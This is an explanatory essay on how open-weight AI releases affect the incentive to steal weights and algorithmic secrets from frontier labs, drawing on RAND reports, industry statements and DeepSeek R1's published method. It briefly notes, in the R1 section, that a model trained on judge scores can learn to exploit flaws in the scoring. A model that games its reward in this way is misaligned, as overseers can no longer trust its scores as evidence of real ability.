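# Whether open release of near-frontier AI models changes the incentive to spy on frontier laboratories

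## What there is to steal from an AI laboratory, and what an open release gives away

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models' answers. Others, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

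Frontier laboratories are developers whose best model is among the most capable in existence, and they hold material that intelligence services, competitors and criminals could use. The question is whether the incentive to spy on them changes when another developer publishes a near-frontier model, one that trails the most capable publicly available model by a few months. One answer is that a free model almost as good as the best leaves little worth stealing. A second is that thieves turn to the unreleased frontier, the models that a laboratory has trained, and may use internally, but has not made generally available. A third is that developers used to publishing their models guard even their best work badly.

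Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than two hundred companies and investors, argues that closed models "can be breached" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It does not argue that publishing weights would make anyone less inclined to attempt a breach.

There is little evidence about what spies want from AI laboratories. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The American research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, both ended up on the open internet, whereas a spy would probably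 have kept them secret. The lack of known thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most claims about motive are therefore inferred from how the stolen material could be used.

### The targets

Weights are the obvious target because they contain the results of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. Neither is a great obstacle to a well-funded thief. RAND noted that the architecture might be inferred from the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that Meta's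 Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its day, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge, separate from the weights, of how to train or run models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, divides this knowledge into methods for the main training run, methods applied after it, and methods for running the finished model cheaply or well. It is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, whereas a stolen weight file lets them use one model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone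 who had obtained the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model of their own far more usable.

Such knowledge is of little use to a thief who cannot act on it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also stressed. In comments that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A stolen recipe would not have closed that gap by itself. But a developer short of chips has the most to gain from methods that need fewer of them. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

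RAND regarded training data as less exclusive than weights, since developers often get the data by scraping public sources or buying from commercial suppliers. But a laboratory has to build reinforcement-learning environments or pay someone else to build them. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, on which a model improves by trial and error.

A spy may also want things that have little to do with any one model. Designs for chips and data centres would help a rival get more computing for its money, and US prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of taking material of this kind. Business plans reveal planned products, prices and purchases. Even a spy who copies nothing can find out how far a rival has got, which helps a government or company judge whether it is behind. Fear of being behind can contribute to an espionage race, in which each side spies more and more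 because it fears that its rival's secrets will give the rival an advantage.

The table sets these targets against what a typical open-weight release gives away.

| Target | What the thief gains | What a typical open-weight release discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Immediate use of the model, free of the developer's monitoring | Fully, for the released model only |
| Algorithmic secrets | Better training or cheaper running of the thief's own models | Partly: the architecture and the code to run the model, sometimes a technical report |
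| Training data and reinforcement-learning environments | Material for training a rival model | Usually not at all |
| Chip and data-centre designs | More computing for the same money | Not at all |
| Business plans | Advance notice of products, prices and deals | Not at all |
| Knowledge of how far a rival has got | Warning of a lead, and a hint of what is feasible | Partly: what the released model can do, but not what remains in the laboratory |

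The upper half of the table follows Bengio and colleagues, who noted that most developers publish weights without the training code or datasets, and that "open-weight" is therefore a more accurate label than "open source". Meta's Llama models came with code for running the model but not for training it. A few developers also publish data and training code. Even the most open release that Bengio and colleagues list includes only weights, data and code, so the entries for chip designs and business plans would stay the same.

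DeepSeek reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, and stated that this figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Open releases seldom describe the experiments that failed, which a competitor would want to know about because they show which expensive ideas to skip.

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a legal paper, similarly divides an AI system into computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), operational records and the people who do the work, and argues that each can be open or closed to a different degree. The paper is about regulation, but the same point applies to espionage. A developer can publish one part completely without changing a spy's interest in the others.

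### Why one developer's release can affect spying on another

An open release discloses only the releasing developer's secrets, so Meta does not reveal OpenAI's weights when it publishes a model. If the release changes the incentive to break into OpenAI, it does so by giving would-be thieves a substitute to download that can do much of the same work.

The value of theft should therefore be defined narrowly, as what a thief gains from stolen material beyond what is free, can be bought, or could soon be built without it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argued that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, frontier weights are not that valuable on the margin. He presented the post as a hasty overview, and it contains no measurements, but it sets out the logic on which the first answer depends.

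How much an open release reduces the value of stealing a closed model depends on the open-weight lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's capability. Estimates vary with the date and the data. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a lag of "only several months", and Nobel and colleagues describe gaps often under six months. These comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. The lag behind unreleased models is longer, but only the laboratories know by how much.

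Openly released weights have advantages over stolen ones of equal quality. A legitimate user can run them, hire people to work on them and build a business on them in public, while a thief has to do this in secret. Running the weights takes the same hardware in either case.

Distillation is another alternative to stealing a model's weights. A developer sends a closed model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July 2026 that this takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. If he is right, distillation lowers the value of stealing weights, much as an open release does. Many of the companies he accuses of distilling also publish their own models' weights.

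An openly released model is a good substitute for stolen weights but a poor one for stolen algorithmic secrets, and it may even increase the incentive to steal those secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that methods applied after the main training run are relatively cheap to use, so they could let small teams or even individuals who can't afford a full training run improve publicly available models. Such methods are of little use to someone with no model to improve, so each strong open-weight release seems to make this kind of secret useful to more people, although nobody appears to have tested whether thieves respond to this.

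### The four elements of a spy's incentive

The value of theft is one of four things that a rational spy has to consider. The others are the chance of success, the cost of the operation and the penalty if caught. In symbols, theft pays when

p × V > C + q × L

where V is the value of the theft, p the chance of success, C the cost, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss that would follow. The loss may be a prison sentence for an employee, or a diplomatic quarrel for a state.

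Open release mainly affects V, the value of the weights to the thief, and a fall in V deters theft only if it takes V below the break-even point. Suppose an operation costs $10 million, has a one-in-five chance of success and carries no penalty. It is worth attempting if the weights are worth more than $50 million to the thief. A free model that cuts their value from $200 million to $100 million would therefore not deter the thief, but one that cuts it to $40 million would. The $10 million is the most that RAND's researchers allow for a standard operation by a leading cyber power, and the other figures are invented. The break-even point may be very low for states, because they have already paid for their tools and staff. RAND observed that one more attack then costs much less than developing the ability to carry it out.

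States also choose among targets. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred of these standard operations a year. If one target lost value, a service with that capacity would probably move the team to another target rather than disband it. This is the main reason to take the second answer seriously.

The other elements can also change somewhat. If openness makes developers careless, as the third answer claims, then p rises for anyone who attacks a careless developer. A published model that is good at hacking could also make break-ins cheaper. Amodei counts cyberattacks among the dangers of powerful models, and considers the risk potentially higher with open weights because developers can hardly monitor their use. A weaker attacker might gain a good deal from such help, though a top intelligence service would probably gain little.

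### Who would steal, and for what

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by capacity. The lowest is roughly a lone amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is a state operation with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Attackers in the same class can have different motives, and a free model satisfies some motives more than others.

States want models for the widest range of reasons. A government that wants a capable model for office work or ordinary surveillance can download one, but an open model won't put it ahead of rivals that can download it too. Amodei's chief fear is an authoritarian state that seeks lasting military superiority, and he argued that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for an army and a security ministry. Banerjee saw decent value for such a state in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up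 AI research. He thought a state was unlikely to publish a stolen model because doing so would reveal the theft.

Competitors want to sell their own models, so algorithmic secrets, data and business plans are more useful to them than stolen weights, which they could never show to customers. Banerjee described how a developer might catch a thief who offered a stolen model to the public. The developer would train the model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on the suspect model. Distillation carries less risk of exposure for a competitor. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the practice stealing, while the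 signatories of the open letter defended distillation as a common technique and objected only to unlawful extraction from closed models. It is also unclear whether the firms acted only as competitors or with a state's support. Amodei maintains that an authoritarian state backs these operations, but he runs a company that competes with the firms.

Criminals would steal a model to sell it or misuse it. Banerjee guessed that a state might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but then doubted the figure, partly because free models are so close behind. Stolen weights appeal to criminals who want to misuse a model because they can remove its safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues noted that this is already much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones. Free models therefore probably replace stolen ones more completely for criminals than for any other group, except when a crime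 needs abilities that only the newest models have.

Leakers with an ideological motive want the model to be public and do not care about its resale price. A good free model may weaken their grievance, or it may persuade them that the remaining secrecy is pointless; there is no evidence either way. A leaker who is an employee may already have access to the files, which removes most of the difficulty of breaking in, and someone who acts on principle may accept the punishment. RAND places insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, which have far more resources, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

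## Meta's Llama 3.1, 2024: the argument that closed models will be stolen anyway

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and called it the first frontier-level open model. On the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the decision in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would not work and would only put the US and its allies at a disadvantage.

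His argument has four premises, the last of which he left partly unstated:

1. America's adversaries are very good at espionage.
2. A model is easy to carry off, because its weights fit on a thumb drive.
3. Most technology companies do not operate in a way that would make such a theft much harder.
4. Startups, universities and small businesses do not steal models, so closure really does keep models from them.

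He concluded that if all models were closed, most likely only a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones. He preferred an open ecosystem in which leading companies worked closely with the government and its allies so that they could use each advance first.

Zuckerberg's premise that a model can fit on a thumb drive is correct. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a one-terabyte drive. But the small size helps only a thief who can already reach the file, and closed developers keep their weights on guarded servers. The argument therefore depends mostly on his premise about company security, for which he offered no evidence and from which he did not exempt Meta.

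The fourth premise is only partly true. A startup or an allied government can buy access to a closed model's answers, but it can't run the model on its own machines, alter it freely or keep using it after the developer withdraws it. These limits matter, but they are a smaller loss than having no access to the model at all.

The argument also applies only to adversaries able to steal a model. If Chinese intelligence copied a closed model and kept the copy to itself, North Korea and ordinary criminals would still not have it, whereas an open release would give it to all of them. Zuckerberg addressed weaker bad actors separately, arguing that governments and large institutions could keep them in check with greater computing power as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. That may be right, but it is a claim about defence, not about whether secrets leak.

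In explaining why openness suited Meta's business, Zuckerberg also claimed that releasing any given model does not give away a massive advantage over the next best models of the time. This argument does not depend on spying, because if several developers have models of about the same quality, a rival denied one of them will soon have something comparable. The claim was reasonable for Llama 3.1, which competed with closed models of similar ability, but it would not hold for a model far ahead of all others. Meta was also giving up less than most developers would, since, as Zuckerberg pointed out, it did not make its money by selling access to models.

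### Claims that spies were already inside

Marc Andreessen had put the case against secrecy more strongly a few months earlier, in an interview recorded in January 2024, Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded, had invested in the open-weight developer Mistral. He thought it very easy to steal a software company's code, for instance by getting the janitorial staff to plug a USB stick into a machine at night. His remedy was to publish the code and write it well enough to stay secure no matter who reads it.

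This familiar argument about software does not apply well to model weights. Someone who steals a banking program's source code usually wants to find flaws and use them against the bank, so they gain little if the code has none. A model thief wants the model itself, and the copy is useful to them however well the model is designed.

In March 2024 Andreessen went further, in an online quarrel with Vinod Khosla, another investor. Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reported that Andreessen took up the comparison "for discussion" and listed what it would require: security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. He saw nothing of the kind at American laboratories, which he likened to Swiss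 cheese, and wrote, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated". He supposed that China was getting nightly downloads of their research and code.

Andreessen called the nightly downloads an assumption and cited no case. They were part of a scenario in which he concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once, before adding that "every part of this is absurd". According to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024), he did not want the government to intervene and meant mainly to expose the folly of OpenAI's turn towards secrecy. He probably believed that the laboratories were easy to penetrate, because he had described software companies in the same way in January without irony. It is less clear that he believed in the nightly downloads. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state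 could easily steal the company's intellectual property, which is a weaker claim than saying that one had done so.

Zuckerberg wrote about models, while Andreessen wrote about research and code, which contain a laboratory's algorithmic secrets. An open-weight release publishes few of those secrets. So even if Andreessen's assumption was right, a spy with nightly access to OpenAI's code would have had about as much reason to keep downloading it after Meta released Llama 3.1 as before.

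US agencies' accusations that Chinese firms distilled American models are some indirect evidence against total penetration, since the firms would have had little need to do so if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service might well keep stolen weights from its country's companies to protect its source, so the accusations show at most that the companies were not receiving everything.

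Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz rejected secrecy on similar grounds. In a talk reported by Columbia Business School, he dismissed the idea that secrecy could secure American leadership, noting that even the Manhattan Project had failed to keep spies out. He thought that restricting AI research would only slow innovation at home, and that the US competes best when everybody can contribute. His firm, a16z, wrote more bluntly in its summary of a podcast episode, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". The wording is the firm's, not Horowitz's. The summary cites no leaks, and the nationality of a company's staff does not show that any of them passed on secrets.

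### Futile secrecy and removed motive

Zuckerberg, in his 2024 essay, and Horowitz, in his remarks, both argued that rival states will get closed models whatever a developer does, so keeping them closed hurts only honest users. This is easy to confuse with a different argument, that spies have less reason to break in anywhere once a good model is free. Neither man claimed that open release would make anyone spy less.

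The futile-secrecy argument gives Meta a reason to publish Llama, because Meta loses nothing by giving away what a rival would have stolen. The removed-motive argument is about whether attackers lose interest in closed laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic after Meta has published. Confirmed thefts soon after a model was finished would support the first argument but not the second, which needs signs that attackers lost interest in closed laboratories after a strong open release.

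No prominent advocate of open weights seems to have made the full case in print that open release removes the motive for theft, though a less visible statement of it may exist. Banerjee comes close in saying that frontier weights are less valuable when open-weight models lag only slightly behind, but he was analysing why someone might steal a model, not recommending that developers publish theirs. *Model Panic*, published in 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours open models, supplies a possible premise. It describes how two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open-weight models to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, without "breaking Mythos out". One could infer that a spy with the same goal need not break in either, but that inference does not appear in its account of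 the results. Its point is about what people can do by running many ordinary models in parallel.

The argument therefore has to be reconstructed from what advocates do say. Zuckerberg said that one model seldom has a massive advantage over the next best. If that is true and the next best model is free, a thief gains little by stealing the best one. Some thieves will then decide that the theft is no longer worth attempting. No advocate appears to have defended this last step.

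That step is hard to reconcile with a strong belief that secrecy is futile. An operation that costs $10 million, succeeds one time in five and carries no penalty breaks even if the weights are worth $50 million, so a free model that cuts their value from $200 million to $40 million removes the incentive to steal them. If the laboratories are as badly guarded as Andreessen described, an operation might instead cost $1 million and succeed 95 times in 100. The break-even value would then be about $1.05 million, and the theft would be worthwhile at either value. These numbers are invented, but in general, the easier theft is, the further an open release has to reduce the closed model's value to deter it.

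Good security and open release could therefore reinforce each other. Security raises the amount a spy must gain for a theft to be worthwhile, and open release reduces what the spy would gain. Anyone who hopes that openness will deter spies thus has a reason to want closed laboratories well guarded, and should not take comfort in the argument that guarding them is hopeless.

Developers' release decisions also leave a motive for theft. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. A developer that releases only models it has already surpassed still has a better one that a thief would want.

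### How certain, how quick and how useful theft must be

The argument that closed models will be stolen anyway is the better documented one. Keeping a model closed gains nothing only if theft is nearly certain, happens soon after the model is finished, and gives the thief about as much as a free download would. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Suppose that a rival would need T months to build or obtain a comparable model honestly, that it steals the closed one with probability p, and that a successful theft takes d months. On average, closure then keeps the model from the rival for

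p × d + (1 − p) × T

months. With T at 12 months, a 95 per cent chance of theft and a delay of one month, closure gains the developer's country only about a month and a half. This is the world Zuckerberg described. If the theft is just as likely but takes nine months, closure gains more than nine months. If it takes one month but succeeds only half the time, closure gains six and a half. High odds of eventual theft are therefore not enough, because a model stolen late may be nearly obsolete.

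Quick theft must also be repeated, since each new model makes the last one less valuable. A thief with an 80 per cent chance of stealing any one model has only about a one-in-three chance of stealing five in a row, if the attempts are independent. They may not be, because a spy who remains undetected inside a network can copy each model as it appears, as in Andreessen's nightly downloads. But Banerjee suggested that laboratories would tighten security after discovering a theft, so attackers might have only "one chance". He expected a state to choose its moment carefully as a result, which would mean leaving earlier models alone while it waited for the right one.

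The need for secrecy also limits how useful stolen weights are. A state that stole GPT-4 would have had to decide which of its companies and agencies to trust with the file, and each additional user would have raised the risk of exposure. This matters a great deal for a national industry but may hardly matter for a small team in a security ministry, so Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for military and intelligence uses than for economic competition.

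The most questionable assumption is that security cannot improve. Many people in 2024 agreed with Zuckerberg and Andreessen that laboratories were badly guarded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year in his essay series Situational Awareness that laboratories measured their security against "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. But he concluded that they should lock down. Khosla likewise wanted the government to provide national cyber protection to the most advanced AI developers and require them to accept it. Poor security is as good a reason to improve it as to give up on secrecy, and the better choice depends on how much protection is achievable, how soon, and how much it would hinder research.

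How easily someone can copy a model's weights out of a laboratory depends partly on how the laboratory sets up its own systems. Copying Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes less than two hours. A simple limit of one megabit per second on data leaving the machines that hold the weights would stretch that to 75 days of continuous transfer, during which someone might notice it. Such a limit would not stop a bribed engineer with physical access to the machines, and it does little to protect algorithmic secrets, which are much smaller and which a person can memorize.

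These accounts of weak security are all more than two years old and describe the laboratories of 2024. Some later evidence suggests that the weakness persisted. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report, circulated inside the Trump White House, according to which all the new American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. But a data centre can be vulnerable without anyone having broken into it. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, which counts only slightly against Andreessen but leaves the claim that theft is nearly certain without public support.

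### The argument in 2026

By July 2026 the industry was making the argument more mildly. Microsoft and 24 other organisations, including Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, were the first to sign the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that adversaries would probably get closed models, but the letter claims only that such models "can be breached". It lists this alongside misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect, and does not mention China or foreign spies.

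The milder claim is much easier to defend, because any computer system can be breached. But a small risk of theft doesn't make it pointless to keep the best models closed, though it might justify having some open ones as a fallback. The wording also made the letter easier for developers of closed models to sign, because they could do so without conceding that rivals already had their secrets. The later list of signatories that Microsoft published includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI, though not Anthropic.

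In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg again defended open models at length but did not mention espionage or the theft of weights. He discussed competition with China in terms of energy supply, export controls on chips and the danger of delaying American releases. His main argument for openness was now that no single company or government should control the most powerful AI. He also repeated his 2024 argument that defenders can counter weaker bad actors because they will have more computing power.

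He did not explain the change. Meta's position had shifted in the meantime. Fortune (2025) had quoted him a year earlier as saying that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that, on the day of the 2026 essay, Meta released a small open model that can run on a personal computer and announced separately that developers would get access to a more powerful one, Muse Spark 1.2. A company with valuable closed models has less reason to say publicly that closed models get stolen, but it is only a guess that this influenced the essay.

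One of his new proposals was that leading laboratories give the government intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved before training is complete, so that officials could prepare for new dangers early. More people would then have access to unreleased models, which would be stored on more machines. If adversaries were as good at espionage as he had written in 2024, those copies would be an obvious target, but he did not discuss how to protect them.

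The 2026 essay also makes it harder to cite Zuckerberg in support of the argument that open release removes the motive to steal. In 2024 he had played down the advantage that a developer gives away by releasing one model. In 2026 he still believed that competitors copy innovations within months, but he added that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. He was writing about companies competing for customers, and a thief could not openly sell a stolen model to those customers. But a state that wanted to find flaws in an enemy's software, or to speed up its own AI research, might value two months just as highly. That state would still have a strong reason to steal the frontier model, even if a model two months behind it were free.

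## DeepSeek R1, 2025: what publishing a method does to the value of a secret

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, but kept the details private and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Two months later DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model, R1, which beat o1 on several reasoning benchmarks, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained how it had trained the model.

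Most open-weight releases reveal few algorithmic secrets, but DeepSeek published R1's method, so R1 is a useful test of how publication affects the value of such secrets. DeepSeek's own method was a substitute for OpenAI's that did much the same job, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely the two resemble each other.

### The recipe

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a general language model whose weights it had already published, and trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple program could compare it with the correct one. In programming, a computer ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself, and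 at this stage it used no human-written examples of how to reason.

The next step was to turn the rewards into learning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek compared each answer's reward r with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Whoever chooses the questions therefore has to match their difficulty to the model's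 ability.

DeepSeek researchers had published this method, group relative policy optimisation, in 2024, before OpenAI showed o1. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The DeepSeek method compares answers within a group instead, which saves the memory and computing power that the second model would use.

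DeepSeek called the result of this first experiment R1-Zero. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its own work. But they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
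2. It applied reinforcement learning to checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects and trained on the collection. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts this collection at about 800,000 samples.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Since no simple rule can check for these qualities, DeepSeek trained other models to judge them.

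In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used judge models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Using them for longer risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in their scoring instead of giving better answers. For the same reason, DeepSeek didn't use judge models to train R1 on reasoning problems. Open releases seldom include warnings like these. DeepSeek has revised the paper since January 2025, so some of the detail may have become public later than the basic recipe.

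Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributed R1's gains in efficiency mainly to its reinforcement learning, despite accusations that DeepSeek had extracted outputs from American models. If he is right, the published method accounts for most of what was new about the model.

### What DeepSeek kept back

Like most developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek did not release its full training data or training code. Chinese developers usually also keep their data-preparation systems private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

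DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the key to better reasoning was a supply of hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power. Their paper supplies none of these. A competitor can write a program to check mathematics answers fairly easily, but collecting suitable questions takes longer, and the computing power has to be bought or rented. The settings in the paper imply that R1-Zero's training used more than five million answers, some tens of thousands of words long. The formula for comparing these answers fits on one line, but building software to produce and score them efficiently on a large cluster takes major engineering work.

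The published weights make up for some of the missing data, since anyone who can run R1 can train another model on its correct solutions. DeepSeek did this to improve several smaller models, which it also published.

The paper also describes R1's limitations. It was not much better than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model at software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. It could not use tools such as search engines, and it sometimes spent far too long on easy questions. DeepSeek also had no dependable way to score writing automatically. Solutions to these problems were among the most valuable algorithmic secrets after January 2025.

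### What was still worth stealing

Once DeepSeek published the basic method, a thief who wanted only that had no reason to steal it. Even before publication, the secret was valuable only until others worked it out. DeepSeek had a comparable model about two months after OpenAI previewed o1 and published its recipe two months after that, so a spy who copied OpenAI's method on the day of the preview would have gained at most a few months on an honest competitor. Publication may also make later secrets lose their value sooner, because many more people can now improve the same basic recipe and may rediscover what a laboratory is hiding.

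But publication can make some secrets more valuable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the basic method is worth $50 million to a rival, and an unpublished refinement is worth another $20 million, but only to someone who already has the basic method. Once the basic method is published, the refinement is worth $20 million to rivals who could not have used it before.

| What the thief obtains | Value before publication | Value after publication |
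|---|---|---|
| Basic method only | $50 million | Nothing |
| Refinement only | Nothing | $20 million |
| Both | $70 million | $20 million |

Publication takes $50 million off the value of stealing everything, but it makes a fragment worth stealing. Fragments are also easier to steal, because an engineer can remember a better scoring rule, or a setting that stops training from collapsing, and mention it in a job interview. A release like R1 would therefore reduce what a spy service gains from lasting access to a laboratory's network, but it might increase what a competitor gains from knowing one talkative employee.

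Publishing a method may also increase the number of possible thieves, as publishing weights may. Before R1, small developers had little use for a trick that made reasoning models cheaper to train, because they could not train such models.

The fall in the value of stealing the published method is much more certain than the rise in the value of stealing unpublished refinements. Nobody needs to steal a method that they can read, but a stolen refinement is useful only if it works with the published method and others do not soon discover it. A refinement designed for OpenAI's own system might not work with DeepSeek's. Both effects are inferences from how useful the material would be, as there is no public evidence that any thief changed targets because of R1.

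### Liang Wenfeng's view of secrets

Six months before R1's release, in a July 2024 Chinese interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang explained why DeepSeek published its work. The interviewer asked whether competitors would quickly copy a new model design that DeepSeek had just published. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which built up know-how and a culture of innovation as it worked. He believed DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect.

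Later in the interview he qualified this, saying, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." He gave the example of Nvidia. He thought its chips were easy to copy in theory, but that a new team would need so long to catch up that Nvidia remained well protected.

A thief hopes to save that time and cost, and Liang's figures suggest that the saving could be large. He estimated that China's best developers might need twice as much computing power as the world's best because of weaker model designs and training methods, and that less efficient use of data might double that again. Someone who stole everything behind that fourfold gap could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. Liang also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money, so even a year of such savings would be very valuable to it.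 His argument explains why DeepSeek lost little by publishing, but it does not rule out large gains from theft.

If most of the value is in the team, the best way to acquire it is to recruit its members. The design the interviewer asked about began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Its members probably learned a good deal that never appeared in a paper, and they would take that knowledge to a new employer.

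Liang was less relaxed about his company's plans. His leaked remarks to investors in 2026 covered pricing, research plans and the supply of Huawei chips, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, though he still seemed to assume that future AI systems would be open.

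### Travel limits on DeepSeek's staff

In March 2025 the American news site The Information, citing three unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. Firstpost's summary of the report said that these employees included research staff and that the aim was to prevent leaks of trade secrets or even state secrets. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed whether the government or DeepSeek's management had ordered the restrictions, or how many of the company's roughly 130 employees they affected. Earlier that month the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against travel to the United States.

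In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some leading AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before travelling abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). It said the agencies chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. 黃 (2026) wrote in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (*怕都跑去美國？*) that by September the requirement extended to the spouses and children of some executives, though it was not a general travel ban. These reports also depend on unnamed sources, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba responded to Bloomberg's questions in May.

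One part of the policy is public. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The rules show that the state has this power, but not that it has used the power against anyone at DeepSeek.

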